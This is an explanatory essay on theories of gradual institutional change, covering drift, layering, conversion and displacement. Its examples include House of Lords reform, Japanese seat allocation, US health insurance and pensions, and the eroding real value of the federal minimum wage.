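# Institutional drift, layering and conversion, and whether AI could erode institutions without a decision to do so

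## What did the theory of gradual institutional change set out to explain?

Gradual institutional change is the slow transformation of a lasting set of rules, such as a constitution, a pension system or a chamber of parliament, through steps that each look minor. Political scientists and sociologists, chiefly Wolfgang Streeck, Kathleen Thelen, James Mahoney and Jacob Hacker, developed a theory of it in the 2000s. They belong to historical institutionalism, the school that explains institutions by their history, their timing and the power struggles behind them. They thought their colleagues had explained well how institutions begin and collapse, but had said little about how they change in the decades in between.

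In this literature, an institution is a lasting set of formal or informal rules, such as statutes or unwritten conventions, that structures how people behave and who gets what. In their 2010 essay *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen observe that nearly all definitions make persistence part of the concept, so that an institution is something people cannot change easily or at once. This is a sensible definition, but it makes continuity look normal and change look like an anomaly.

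A rule's text, the way people apply it, and its effect are separate things. A statute may reserve unemployment benefit for people who are "actively seeking work", for example, but officials have to decide what counts as seeking and which jobs a claimant may turn down. What the benefit does for the unemployed depends on those judgements and on matters outside the statute, such as rents and the number of vacancies. Even if the legislature never amends the statute, officials may grow stricter, or they may carry on as before while rising rents make the payment worth less.

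The way a law is applied can differ greatly from its text. Mahoney and Thelen take an example from the political scientist Robert Lieberman. In 1964 the US Congress created a commission to enforce equal opportunity in employment, but kept it weak so that the law would pass. The commission's officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and judges read the law broadly. The result was one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

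### Long stability and sudden breaks

The older picture of institutional change rests on two ideas. The first, path dependence, is the tendency of an early choice to become harder to undo as people invest in it, learn how it works and build other things around it. The standard example is the typewriter's keyboard layout, which computers still use. A political example is France's permanent seat on the UN Security Council, which reflects the country's standing at the end of the Second World War. Diplomats designing the council decades later would probably not have given France the seat, but they have never had occasion to start over.

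A critical juncture is a short period in which the usual constraints loosen and choices set a lasting course, as after a war or a revolution. Together, the two ideas imply long stretches of stability with occasional breaks, a pattern social scientists call punctuated equilibrium. Ira Katznelson, a historical institutionalist, concluded that institutions mostly constrain people in settled times, while critical junctures give people an opening to change the direction of development.

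On this view, institutions can last for quite different reasons. In an earlier essay, published in French, Thelen credits Mahoney with distinguishing four: people find the institution useful, it serves some function in a larger system, powerful groups protect it, or the public thinks it legitimate. She also takes up the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's point that the causes that created an institution need not be the ones that keep it going. A researcher may therefore know why a pension system began without knowing what sustains it now, or what would have to weaken for it to change.

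According to Mahoney and Thelen, none of the three main schools of institutional analysis had much to say about that last question. Sociological institutionalists treat institutions as conventions and shared scripts. People follow them because they have learned what is appropriate or because no alternative occurs to them, and new organisations copy the form of existing ones. This explains very well why institutions persist, but it is hard to see how people would come to challenge a convention they never examine. Scholars of this school therefore usually attribute change to outside sources, such as imported ideas or shifts in law and markets.

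Rational-choice institutionalists reach the same difficulty through game theory. They think of an institution as an equilibrium, in which each person's behaviour is the best response to everyone else's. Nobody in an equilibrium has a reason to act differently, so change has to come from outside. Avner Greif and David Laitin acknowledged this problem in 2004 and tried to solve it. They argued that an institution in operation slowly alters some of the background conditions that analysts had treated as fixed, which widens or narrows the range of situations in which it can sustain itself. They used this idea to explain why social order decayed in only one of the medieval republics of Venice and Genoa, and why ethnic divisions faded in only one of Estonia and Nigeria. Mahoney and Thelen accept that this explains the cases, but object that the framework gives no way to predict which background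 conditions an institution will wear away.

Historical institutionalists had the least excuse for neglecting gradual change, since they study long periods and regard institutions as the legacies of political struggles. Yet much of their work on path dependence tried to explain why an arrangement had survived, often by arguing that the winners of an early contest used their gains to entrench themselves. They too relied on critical junctures to explain change. Mahoney and Thelen cite other work in this literature suggesting that true lock-in is rare. If so, institutions would ordinarily evolve slowly, and the theories had concentrated on exceptional cases.

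### Pace and outcome as separate questions

The neglect affected a debate in the 1990s and early 2000s about rich capitalist economies. Some scholars expected globalisation to push these economies towards a single model, while others held that national models, such as the German or the Japanese, were distinct and stable. In 2005 Streeck and Thelen rejected convergence in *Beyond Continuity*, a collection of studies of welfare states, finance, labour relations and competition law, but they also thought that the defenders of stable national models were misreading their own evidence. They complained that these scholars either understated reforms or treated them as minor adjustments that helped the existing system to carry on.

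They thought the mistake was to infer the size of a change from its speed. To correct it, they drew up a table with the process of change on one axis and its result on the other.

| | Result: continuity | Result: discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| **Incremental process** | Reproduction by adaptation | Gradual transformation |
| **Abrupt process** | Survival and return | Breakdown and replacement |

The older view covers two of these cells, "reproduction by adaptation" and "breakdown and replacement". In the first, people make small adjustments and the institution goes on doing what it did. In the second, a revolution or collapse ends the old rules and others replace them. In a third cell, "survival and return", the old arrangements come back after an upheaval such as a military occupation. The neglected cell is "gradual transformation", in which an institution becomes something else without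 any abrupt break. In *Radical Change as Gradual Transformation*, Dolata (2011) also separates the pace of change from its outcome when he studies how new technologies remake whole industries.

Classifying a case with the table takes judgment. Whether a result counts as continuity depends on which feature of the institution one treats as essential, and whether a process counts as abrupt depends on how long a period one looks at. Classifying a case also doesn't explain it. In *Bringing Ideas and Discourse Back into the Explanation of Change*, Schmidt makes this criticism of historical institutionalism in general. She says the approach tends to be static, and that its practitioners mostly describe incremental change when they do address it. She wants them to add an account of ideas and of how politicians argue for them. Mahoney and Thelen partly concede the point. They call the 2005 work an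 inventory of common patterns, and say the next task is to find out which properties of institutions allow change and who takes advantage of them.

### The House of Lords

"A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change" opens with the House of Lords, the upper house of the British Parliament. The Lords took shape in the thirteenth century out of informal consultations between the Crown and powerful landowners, and by the early nineteenth century its members inherited their seats. The Labour Party had wanted to abolish it since the party's founding in 1900. Labour governments had repeated opportunities to do so during the twentieth century but did not take them, and the Lords changed through a series of limited reforms instead.

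The 1911 reform of the House of Lords came out of a crisis. In November 1909 the Conservative majority in the Lords rejected the Liberal government's budget, and the future of the chamber then dominated two general elections, as UK Parliament's *Parliament Act 1911* recounts. The peers gave way in August 1911, by 131 votes to 114. Under the *Parliament Act 1911*, a bill on taxes or public spending becomes law without their consent if they do not pass it unamended within a month. The Act also replaced their veto over most other public bills with a power of delay, which now lasts about a year. Parliament meant this as a stopgap. The preamble declared its intention to create a second chamber "constituted on a popular instead of hereditary basis", but said this could not be done immediately, and Parliament has still not done it.

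A Conservative government's *Life Peerages Act 1958* let the Crown appoint members of the House of Lords for life, including women, and took nothing from hereditary peers. The bill had one clause and some 230 words, according to the Conservative peer and historian Alistair Lexden. The Act's effect grew with each appointment. By 1 November 1999, 542 life peers sat beside 758 hereditary ones, according to the official notes to the *House of Lords Act 1999*. That Act, which Mahoney and Thelen date to 2000, removed all but 92 of the hereditary members. The 92 were to stay until Parliament agreed on a fuller reform, and remained for more than 25 years. The *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* received royal assent on 18 March and removed the remaining hereditary seats on 29 April.

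Plans to remake the chamber all at once have fared worse. UK Parliament's chronology includes a 1968–69 bill that the prime minister abandoned after debate in both Houses, and a committee's 1978 proposal to elect two-thirds of the chamber's members, which no government took up. The choice between the two methods is still debated. *The Challenge of Lords Reform* (Horne, 2026) defends incremental change against the Labour politician Andy Burnham's proposals for wholesale reform.

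Statutes and head counts document the change in the House of Lords' membership well. Mahoney and Thelen also claim that the Lords went from a bastion of traditional interests to a defender of individual rights, but for this they cite only a 2006 article in *The Economist*. A change in what a chamber does is harder to document than a change in who sits in it, partly because so much depends on how people use their powers. UK Parliament's *Legislation affecting the House of Lords* lists only four times since 1949 that the Commons has overridden the Lords under the Parliament Acts. Nearly all the bargaining between the two Houses takes place without the Commons invoking those Acts.

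Where the Lords belong in the table also depends on the standard and the period the observer chooses. They count as a gradual transformation, completed in 2026, if the standard is whether members inherit their seats. But voters still do not elect the chamber, so measured against the promise of 1911 the case is one of continuity. The events of 1909–11 look very much like a critical juncture on their own, and become one of several steps only when the observer considers the whole century.

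However the change in the House of Lords is measured, every step was a decision with a date, a text and a government that proposed it, so a historian can look up who made each change and when. The transformation was gradual because the decisions were small and far apart, and no single vote turned an assembly of hereditary landowners into an appointed chamber.

### Why stability takes work

Reform of the House of Lords came in small pieces partly because of veto players, the people or bodies whose agreement is needed to change a rule. A veto player's strength varies with the rule at issue. An independent central bank, for example, may be able to block a change in financial regulation but have no say over welfare. Before 1911 the Lords could veto their own reform, and even afterwards they could make it slow and unpleasant. According to Telemundo Nebraska's *Lords a-leaving*, the government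 of 1999 left 92 hereditary peers in place to avoid a rebellion by the aristocrats. In 2026 the peers again held out for a compromise, under which some of the departing members return with life peerages.

Mahoney and Thelen build their general theory on such bargains. In their view, an institution is above all a means of distributing power and resources. Any set of rules benefits some people more than others, so people with different resources fight over which rules to adopt. Sometimes one side is strong enough to design the institution it wants, but often the outcome is a compromise that nobody intended, or an ambiguous one that the parties can accept because each interprets it differently.

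An institution's survival is therefore not automatic. The losers remain, and the people who benefit have to keep assembling support and winning arguments about what the rules mean. Dan Slater's study of Indonesia, in the same volume, is meant to show this for a dictatorship. He argues that Suharto's regime lasted as long as it did because Suharto kept building and replacing coalitions. This also weakened the institutions he had co-opted, including those he needed for coercion, and contributed to the regime's eventual collapse. Hall and Thelen likewise attribute the persistence of economic institutions in rich democracies to the benefits that coalitions draw from them and to continuous political mobilisation.

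An institution's supporters may change over time, and they may not want what its founders wanted. Franklin Roosevelt had American workers pay contributions towards their own Social Security pensions because he feared that populists would otherwise expand the programme recklessly. Alan Jacobs shows in another chapter that, long after that threat had passed, the same contributions protected the programme against conservatives who wanted to cut it.

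On this view, stability and change have the same source. An institution that lasts only as long as people maintain it can change when the balance of power shifts. The institution may cause that shift itself, for instance by treating a group so badly that its members organise. Change can also come from the gap between a rule and its enforcement, which is where Mahoney and Thelen expect most incremental change to begin. They call the result displacement when people replace the old rules, layering when people add to them, drift when people let them become outdated, and conversion when people use them for new purposes.

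The House of Lords is only a partial example of this, because it changed slowly through decisions that governments made at long intervals. An institution that depends on upkeep could also change because the upkeep stopped, without a bill or vote for a historian to find. Does slow change also mean change that nobody decides?

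## How do drift, layering, conversion and displacement work?

Some types of slow institutional change tend to require more decisions than others. To replace a rule, somebody has to draft a new one and persuade others to accept it, whereas a rule can go out of date while nobody pays attention to it. Mahoney and Thelen distinguish their four types by what happens to the old rules and whether people introduce new ones.

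In displacement, which can be as abrupt as a revolution but can also be slow, new rules take the place of old ones. In layering they join them. Drift and conversion both leave the rules as they are on paper. With drift, the effect changes because circumstances change and nobody updates the rules; with conversion, it changes because people reinterpret the rules or redirect them to new purposes. Mahoney and Thelen set out the differences in a table, which reads as follows with the types as rows:

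| Type | Removal of old rules | Neglect of old rules | Changed impact or application of old rules | Introduction of new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Displacement** | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| **Layering** | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Drift** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Conversion** | No | No | Yes | No |

Displacement presumably has dashes because people cannot neglect or reinterpret a rule that no longer exists. The third "no" for layering is harder to understand, since Mahoney and Thelen also write that the new rules change how the original ones structure behaviour. They probably mean that people apply the old rules as before, and that any change in their effect comes from the new rules.

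A simple formula, which Mahoney and Thelen do not use themselves, helps to keep the types apart:

effect = f(rules, application, circumstances)

Application here means the way officials, judges and others interpret and enforce a rule. Circumstances are everything outside the institution that bears on the result, such as prices, technology or where people live. The f only means "depends on", and nobody could calculate it. Let R, A and C stand for the rules, application and circumstances at the start, N for an added rule, and a prime mark for something that has changed. In their pure form, the types then look like this:

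| Type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | f(R, A, C) | f(R, A, C′) |
| Conversion | f(R, A, C) | f(R, A′, C) |
| Layering | f(R, A, C) | f(R + N, A, C) |
| Displacement | f(R, A, C) | f(R′, A, C) |

Each type of change leaves historians different evidence. Layering or displacement by legislation leaves a dated text, as the House of Lords reforms did. Conversion leaves court rulings, official guidance or internal memos. Drift may leave nothing in the institution's own records, because the change happened outside it.

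### A case of each type

Mahoney and Thelen's example of drift is the allocation of seats in Japan's parliament, the Diet. The law gave each electoral district a set number of seats, and then many people moved from the countryside to the cities. Suppose a rural and an urban district each have 100,000 voters and one seat. If 50,000 voters move to the city, the rural district has 50,000 voters and the urban one has 150,000, but each still elects one member. A rural vote now has three times the weight of an urban one, although neither the law nor the way officials count votes has changed. According to Mahoney and Thelen, the Liberal Democratic Party maintained its dominance of Japanese politics partly by neglecting to move seats to the cities.

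Updating means revising a rule so that it keeps its original effect. In this case, that would have meant moving seats as people moved. A law that redistributed seats automatically after every census would have done the same without further votes. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015) argue in *Drift and conversion* that the likelihood of drift depends on how sensitive a rule's effects are to its surroundings, whether its design encourages updating, and how easily opponents can block an update. A minimum wage fixed in dollars, like the American one, is very exposed to drift because rising prices reduce its value.

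Pensions are the main example of layering. Conservatives in much of Europe wanted to dismantle public pension schemes. Social democrats prevented that but failed to keep out voluntary private pensions as a supplement. Conservatives hope these will gradually tilt the balance towards private schemes. Hall (2009), in *Historical Institutionalism in Rationalist and Sociological Perspective*, gives a reason why this might happen. Once people have adjusted their saving to a pension system, they favour reforms that improve it and resist any that would make their habits unprofitable. Everyone who takes out a private pension therefore gains an interest in keeping private pensions attractive.

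School vouchers, which let parents spend public money at a school of their choice, could work similarly. A legislature can add vouchers to a system of neighbourhood schools without changing the rules for those schools. But if enough pupils leave, the schools lose the enrolment and local funding that the old rules depend on.

Mahoney and Thelen report only what conservatives hope for in the pension case and what vouchers are "likely" to do, so neither example shows that layering transforms the older institution. Adding a private layer can also increase support for a public one. Hall retells the political scientist Peter Swenson's account of Sweden, where wage agreements limited pay differences between industries. Some firms began to offer private pensions to attract skilled workers, which annoyed other firms. Universal public pensions then appealed to employers as a way to end the practice.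 American employers, who were allowed to compete for workers through better pay and benefits, disliked the idea of universal pensions. The effect of private pensions on support for public ones depended on a third institution, the system of wage bargaining.

Hacker and colleagues illustrate conversion with the Sherman Antitrust Act. Congress passed it in 1890, amid widespread concern about collusion between companies, to break up business trusts that were "in restraint of trade". Corporations then persuaded federal courts that workers who organised a union were also acting in restraint of trade. This let businesses use the act against organised labour without any change to its text.

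Conversion can also be reversed. The commerce clause of the US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states. As Mahoney and Thelen recount, a broad reading of the clause supported labour rights during the 1930s New Deal and civil rights laws in the 1960s. From the 1990s, the Supreme Court under William Rehnquist read it more narrowly and used it to limit what Congress could legislate on.

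Mahoney and Thelen give China and Cuba as examples of slow displacement, where markets compete with an older system of state control. Once the rules allow a market, firms and workers who can do better there start to leave the state system. If its defenders cannot stop them, the state system gradually loses importance, and it may already have been displaced by the time it is formally abolished, if it ever is.

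Displacement differs from layering in that the new rules compete with the old ones instead of supplementing them. The distinction can be hard to apply. School vouchers make schools compete for pupils, yet Mahoney and Thelen class them as layering. It may become clear whether an addition supplements an institution or competes with it only after people have had years to choose between them.

### Exhaustion

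Streeck and Thelen's 2005 classification included a fifth type, exhaustion. Streeck later wrote that in exhaustion an institution "withers away" because it has overextended itself and can no longer do what its founders created it to do. In 2010 Mahoney and Thelen said they were following the 2005 classification, but they listed only four types and did not explain why they left out exhaustion.

Other scholars kept exhaustion as a fifth type. *Through Thelen's Lens* applies all five types to more than a hundred years of Dutch construction regulation. *Liberalization by Exhaustion* uses the fifth to explain changes in Germany's welfare state and vocational training system. It argues that these institutions overextended their resources, which turned a balanced, consensual relationship between the state, employers and unions into an unequal, hostile one.

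Exhaustion may have been dropped because it describes a cause of change, whereas the other four describe where the change takes place. In terms of the formula, the institution's own effects alter its circumstances, for example by using up the money or goodwill it depends on. The result looks like drift, except that the pressure comes from inside, so someone who watches only for outside shocks will miss it.

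### Predicting the type of change

Mahoney and Thelen also adapt a scheme of Hacker's to predict which type of change will occur. They ask whether defenders of the status quo have strong or weak means of vetoing change, and whether the people who interpret or enforce the rule have much or little discretion.

If vetoes are strong, reformers cannot repeal the old rule, and they will find it hard to convert because its defenders can often block new ways of applying it. Layering remains possible, since people who can protect an old rule cannot always prevent an addition. Drift also remains possible, because defenders can use a veto to block changes but would have to get the rule updated to prevent drift.

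Discretion matters because conversion requires a rule that is vague enough to bear different readings. Mahoney and Thelen think that drift requires discretion too, since it often takes the form of a growing gap between a rule and its enforcement. People who layer or displace rules do not need any ambiguity in the old ones. Together, the answers give a prediction for each combination:

| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
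|---|---|---|
| **Strong vetoes** | Layering | Drift |
| **Weak vetoes** | Displacement | Conversion |

European pensions fit this scheme well. Social democrats were strong enough to protect public pensions, and if the rules left officials little to interpret, opponents had reason to add private pensions instead. The Diet fits less well, because a law that gives each district a fixed number of seats also leaves officials nothing to interpret, and the party that benefited could block any change. Strong vetoes and little discretion should have led to layering, but Mahoney and Thelen themselves call the case drift. The minimum wage has the same problem, since officials cannot interpret a dollar amount more generously when prices rise. In both cases the exact rule made drift more likely, because officials had too little discretion to adjust how they applied it as circumstances changed.

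Mahoney and Thelen expect conversion where vetoes are weak, but Hacker (2004) expects it where they are strong. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, he expects people who want to change a popular institution, but would find open reform difficult, to alter how it operates on the ground, prevent its adaptation to new circumstances, or build new institutions on top of it. The first of these is close to conversion.

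The American cases seem to favour Hacker. The United States is a standard example of a political system with many veto players, yet its courts reinterpreted both the Sherman Act and the commerce clause. Mahoney and Thelen could reply that the power to block a bill in Congress cannot stop a judge's ruling, and they note that people may hold vetoes over a rule's text, its application or both. But that reply requires measuring two kinds of veto, and their scheme allows for only one.

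### The people who bring change about

Each combination of vetoes and discretion also favours a certain kind of person or group. Mahoney and Thelen call these people and groups change agents, and classify them by whether they want to preserve the institution and whether they follow its rules.

| Agent | Wants to preserve the institution | Follows its rules | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurrectionaries | No | No | Displacement |
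| Symbionts | Yes | No | Drift, if parasitic |
| Subversives | No | Yes | Layering |
| Opportunists | Yes or no | Yes or no | Conversion |

Insurrectionaries mobilise openly against an institution and want to displace it quickly, though they will accept doing so slowly. To win, they often need the support of opportunists, who have no firm view of the institution and use whatever openings it offers. Opportunists usually find it easier to exploit a rule than to fight it, so they help keep institutions as they are until change begins to look inevitable. Mahoney and Thelen cite Timur Kuran's work on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, where many people revealed their opposition only after a critical mass of others had done so.

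French employers acted as opportunists in the 1980s. A Socialist government had passed the Auroux laws to strengthen the country's weak trade unions by giving workers more voice inside firms. According to the political scientist Chris Howell, employers exploited ambiguities in the laws to set up company-level forms of representation that competed with the unions and weakened them further.

Subversives want to get rid of an institution, but they obey its rules and hide how much they dislike it. In the same volume as Mahoney and Thelen's essay, Tulia Falleti describes how advocates of locally run health care in Brazil worked their way into existing institutions under the authoritarian regime. The regime's efforts to extend its reach into the countryside gave them openings to build local services. When democracy returned, Brazil adopted a universal, decentralised health system that had been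 taking shape for years. Paul Pierson compared such people to "termites in the basement", because the damage builds up slowly before it suddenly shows.

Symbionts depend on an institution that they did not create and want it to survive. Mutualistic symbionts bend its rules in ways that serve its purpose, which tends to widen its support. Parasitic symbionts exploit it in ways that defeat its purpose, and so undermine it.

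Ato Onoma's chapter on land titles in Kenya, also in that volume, shows how parasites do this. The colonial government introduced land documents for European settlers in the early 1900s and later extended them to Africans. The government that took over at independence in 1963 embraced the system. Con men then exploited people's trust in the documents by selling fakes. Politicians could have suppressed the fraud, but they copied the con men's methods and traded protection of property for political support. By 2004, title registration had fallen into disrepute.

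Many observers blamed this on the return of multiparty politics in 1991, but Onoma objects that the fraud of the 1990s closely resembled fraud in the 1970s, and that Kenya's High Court had already cancelled hundreds of title deeds by May 1991, months before the announcement of multiparty democracy. The Kenyan case resembles exhaustion in that a single forgery does little harm to a land registry, but thousands destroy the trust that makes forgery profitable.

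None of the four agents in the table clearly matches a party that causes drift by keeping an outdated electoral law and obeying it to the letter. Such a party wants to preserve the institution and follows its rules, as any supporter would. The Liberal Democrats in Japan did not need to cheat like the Kenyan con men, because the law increasingly favoured them.

The labels can also be difficult to assign before the outcome is known. A successful subversive looks like a loyal supporter, and Mahoney and Thelen stress that these are roles, so the same group may be an opportunist in one dispute and an insurrectionary in another. *Studying Incremental Institutional Change* (van der Heijden and Kuhlmann, 2017) reviewed the empirical studies that applied the theory between 2005 and 2015. It found considerable support for three complaints critics had made from the start: the theory's concepts are unclear,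 its account of agency is too static, and it has little analytical power.

### Change with and without a coalition

In the volume's concluding chapter, Hall reads the work of historical institutionalists in two ways. On a rationalist reading, institutions usually change when enough people form a coalition for the change. Forming one is hard, even when most of them would gain. They cannot be sure how new rules will work in disputes they have not foreseen, so they may prefer the rules they know. They have to organise, which is easier for employers than for workers. They also have to agree on how to share the gains, and they care about fairness as well as how much they get.

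The sociological reading starts from the ambiguity of rules. If people are always interpreting an institution, its meaning can shift through many separate reinterpretations, some too small for anyone to contest. People can also stop complying one by one, without agreeing to do so. Hall cites research by Thelen and Ikuo Kume on Germany, where firms gradually left the employers' associations and so transformed wage bargaining. Reformers may also experiment. In France, according to Bruno Palier, a series of negotiations together profoundly transformed social security, although the participants rarely agreed even on what each round had achieved.

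A legislature needs a coalition to layer new rules onto old ones or to displace the old ones outright. Conversion can happen as people separately reinterpret the rules, and slow displacement as they separately abandon them, though someone may also organise either. Under drift, the rules stay the same while changing circumstances alter their effect, so those who want to preserve the old effect need a coalition to update the rules. This gives a large advantage to whoever gains from delay.

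Hall also warns of a difficulty in the whole approach. Scholars who explain why institutions shape behaviour tend to exaggerate how solid institutions are. But if scholars emphasise how easily people can bend them, it becomes unclear when an institution is influencing behaviour and when people are merely fighting over it.

Capoccia, in *When do institutions “bite”?*, thinks that theorists of gradual change have gone too far in the second direction. He identifies two ways an institution can help its defenders resist pressure from below. It may entrench ideas about what is proper, so that people who defect or reinterpret the rules suffer consequences. It may also let incumbents control the timing of reform, so that they can wait until the public loses interest. Capoccia also objects that the scheme of vetoes and discretion tacitly assumes that powerful elites bring about change as a deliberate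 strategy. The scheme leaves out change that comes from many people failing to comply, which the same theorists also describe.

### Several types in one institution

Institutions usually change in more than one way. Adding life peers to the House of Lords was layering, while later removing the hereditary peers was closer to displacement. If the Lords have also become defenders of civil liberties, as Mahoney and Thelen claim, that is conversion, because the members are using old powers for a new purpose.

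Germany's vocational training system is a more complicated example. Thelen (2009), in *Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies*, traces its core to a law that an authoritarian government passed in 1897. The government wanted to support independent artisans as a political counterweight to a revolutionary workers' movement, and it gave neither industry nor the unions a role. A century later the system was central to cooperation between employers and unions. The unions had opposed it at first, but as more of their members earned its qualifications, they developed an interest in controlling it.

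This is conversion, since an institution built to weaken unions came to serve them. But the system's circumstances also changed as the artisan economy declined, and Thelen describes changes in the system's form as well as its functions. She adds that the most important revisions took place outside the great breaks in German history, such as the two defeats in war. *Liberalization by Exhaustion* argues that the same training system has since worn itself out. An institution can evidently go through several types of change in succession, so the label depends on the period studied.

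Drift can also lead to layering. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, argue that people who lose from drift often cannot get the old rule revised, so they build new rules around it. In the United States, they may turn to state governments or the courts when Congress is deadlocked. Because the old rule is still in force, the new ones have to fit around it, which creates conflicts and overlaps that nobody would have designed. A researcher who looked only at the new rules would record layering and miss the drift that caused it.

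### Where drift ends and conversion begins

The boundary between drift and conversion is the most awkward. Mahoney and Thelen illustrate drift with workplace safety in the United States, where the law has stayed the same but results have varied widely between presidents, depending on how vigorously the Occupational Safety and Health Administration enforces it. They say the same about union organising, where much depends on whom the president appoints to the National Labor Relations Board, the body that interprets and enforces labour law. Yet they define drift as a change in a rule's impact due to shifts in the environment, and a president who appoints less strict officials changes how the law is applied.

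Galvin and Hacker, by contrast, use the term "drift" only when the formal rules and their interpretation both stay the same while the outside context changes. Enforcement can still drift under this definition if the number of inspectors doesn't keep up with a growing population.

Suppose 100 inspectors make 10,000 visits a year and have 50,000 workplaces to cover, so they reach each one every five years. If the number of workplaces doubles and nothing else changes, they reach each one every ten years, and the safety law has drifted. If the government instead dismisses half the inspectors, the interval is also ten years, but someone has weakened the application of the law. Statistics on inspections per workplace would be identical in the two cases.

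It is doubtful whether the second case counts as conversion either. Conversion means redirecting a rule to a new purpose, as corporations did with the Sherman Act. A government that merely stops enforcing a rule may have no new purpose for it. Galvin and Hacker acknowledge that drift and conversion often overlap. They cite Suzanne Mettler's work on officials who put off maintaining a policy, and they regard such delay as a type of conversion that closely resembles drift.

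The disagreement comes from two ways of telling the types apart. Mahoney and Thelen look at conduct, so neglect leads to drift and active exploitation of ambiguity leads to conversion. This usefully groups cases with similar politics, since people who keep an agency short of inspectors and people who refuse to update a law both benefit from inaction. Galvin and Hacker look at where the change took place. Their test is easier to apply, because a researcher can establish whether an agency changed its guidance or staffing without knowing what anyone intended. But it excludes some of Mahoney and Thelen's cases, probably including Kenya, where politicians changed how the state protected property.

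Scholars have been broadening these terms for some time. In *Institutional Layering*, van der Heijden (2011) reviews sixty years of writing on layering and observes that the concept has itself changed incrementally. In their later review, van der Heijden and Kuhlmann found that researchers try to repair the theory by widening its concepts or inventing new ones, which weakens it further. Under the narrow definition of drift, evidence can at least refute a claim that an institution has drifted, because anyone who makes that claim has to show that the institution's rules and their application stayed the same and that changed circumstances account for the new effect.

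## What do documented cases of drift show, and how is it measured?

Hacker developed the idea of drift to dispute the conclusion, held by most specialists by the early 2000s, that welfare states had survived two decades of attempts to cut them. Paul Pierson had supplied the standard explanation in 1994. Expanding a social programme gives a particular group a visible benefit and spreads the cost over all taxpayers, whereas cutting it imposes a visible loss on that group for a saving that hardly anyone notices. The programmes were also popular, and the people who relied on them had organised to defend them. Pierson compared Britain with the United States and judged that the basic structure of social policy had stayed fairly stable.

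Hacker agreed that large cuts were rare, but objected that his colleagues counted only the changes governments enacted and so missed what people achieve by blocking laws. In the early 1990s, for example, President Bill Clinton tried to extend health coverage as private insurance declined, and a coalition of conservatives, employers, insurers and medical interests defeated his plan. The defeat left the law unchanged, so a count of cuts would not include it.

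Hacker looked at how much public and private schemes together protected people against risks such as illness, unemployment and old age. This protection can shrink when a legislature cuts benefits, when officials and employers apply the rules less generously, or when the risks grow while the benefits stay the same.

### Health insurance and pensions

In the United States, most people of working age get health insurance through an employer. The government subsidises this by not taxing the benefit, but during the period Hacker studied it left employers free to decide whether to offer any. His figures show a steep decline:

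| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with private health insurance | More than 80% (mid-1970s) | Less than 70% (early 1990s) |
| Workers with insurance from their own employer | 66% (1979) | 54% (1998) |
| The same, among the lowest-paid fifth | Almost 42% (1979) | Just over 26% (1998) |

According to Hacker, the main cause was that medical costs rose much faster than median wages. Public programmes offset part of the loss. Congress extended Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, in the 1980s and added a scheme for children in 1997. Even so, the number of people uninsured for a whole year rose by about a million annually for more than a decade, to some 43 million.

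A clause in ERISA, a 1974 law on workplace benefits, contributed to this drift. It exempted employers from state regulation if they paid their workers' medical claims directly. Hardly anyone noticed the clause at the time, but many large employers then began to self-insure in this way, partly to avoid regulation and partly to stop sharing costs with other firms' workers. That made insurance harder to get for small firms and people with chronic illnesses. To keep the exemption, large employers only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which they did fairly easily.

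American employers used to promise a pension of a set amount, based on a worker's earnings and years of service. Since the 1970s they have increasingly offered accounts such as the 401(k) instead, in which workers bear the risk of bad investments. Between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s, the value of pension benefits to current workers fell in every income group, and fastest among the lowest paid. Two-thirds of the nearly $100 billion in federal tax breaks for retirement saving went to the best-off fifth of the population.

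The pension figures are weak evidence of drift because the rules changed. Congress overhauled Social Security in 1977 and 1983 and repeatedly extended the tax breaks for private accounts. Hacker himself classifies the employers' move to 401(k)s as mostly conversion and the tax breaks as layering.

He is less consistent about workplace benefits. He gives changes in private benefits as his first example of drift, then lists employers' restructuring of those benefits as his example of conversion, and later calls the decline of private health insurance a textbook case of both. Which label fits depends on whether employers are part of the institution. If they are running a publicly subsidised insurance scheme, dropping coverage changes how the scheme operates, which is closer to conversion. If they are outside the institution, dropping coverage is a change in its circumstances, which is drift.

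Hacker called his survey of the smaller programmes "an impressionistic tally" and asked for better data on what policies do in practice. His most striking figure was that family incomes were roughly five times as unstable at a peak in the mid-1990s as in the early 1970s, but he described the findings behind it as preliminary.

### The minimum wage since 2009

The federal minimum wage is easier to measure, because the rule is a single number. Congress last raised it, to $7.25 an hour, in July 2009, when the consumer price index stood at 215.351. By October 2026, the latest month available, the index had reached 337.511, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The ratio of the two gives the rate's present value in July 2009 dollars, and also the rate that would have kept pace with prices:

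value in July 2009 dollars = $7.25 × 215.351 / 337.511 ≈ $4.63

rate needed to keep pace = $7.25 × 337.511 / 215.351 ≈ $11.36

The minimum wage has therefore lost about 36% of its purchasing power. Published estimates are slightly lower. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities puts the loss since 2009 at 34% (*The Minimum Wage*), and the Economic Policy Institute puts it at 30% (*Setting high standards for a federal minimum wage*). Both think tanks favour a higher rate. The estimates differ partly because they use different dates, and probably also because they use different price indexes. Zipperer's *Real value of the minimum wage* uses a "chained" index, which rises more slowly because it accounts for shoppers switching to cheaper goods. By that measure, the minimum wage was worth 30% less in January 2025 than 15 years earlier.

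The federal minimum wage was still $7.25 an hour in November 2026, and 20 states had no higher rate, according to *Jeffries says minimum wage must "be raised"* (Stanton, 2026). Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said the rate needed to go up. But they will have at most 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, where a minority can block most bills unless 60 senators vote to proceed. It is also uncertain whether President Donald Trump would sign an increase.

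Hacker's earlier version of Mahoney and Thelen's scheme correctly predicts drift in the federal minimum wage. He expected drift where new laws are hard to pass and the existing policy is hard to repurpose. He expected layering where the policy is equally hard to repurpose but new laws are easier to pass, which fits what many states have done. The Center for Economic and Policy Research's *The Federal Minimum Wage Hits a Seven-Decade Low* reports that 30 states and Washington, D.C. have set minimum wages above the federal one.

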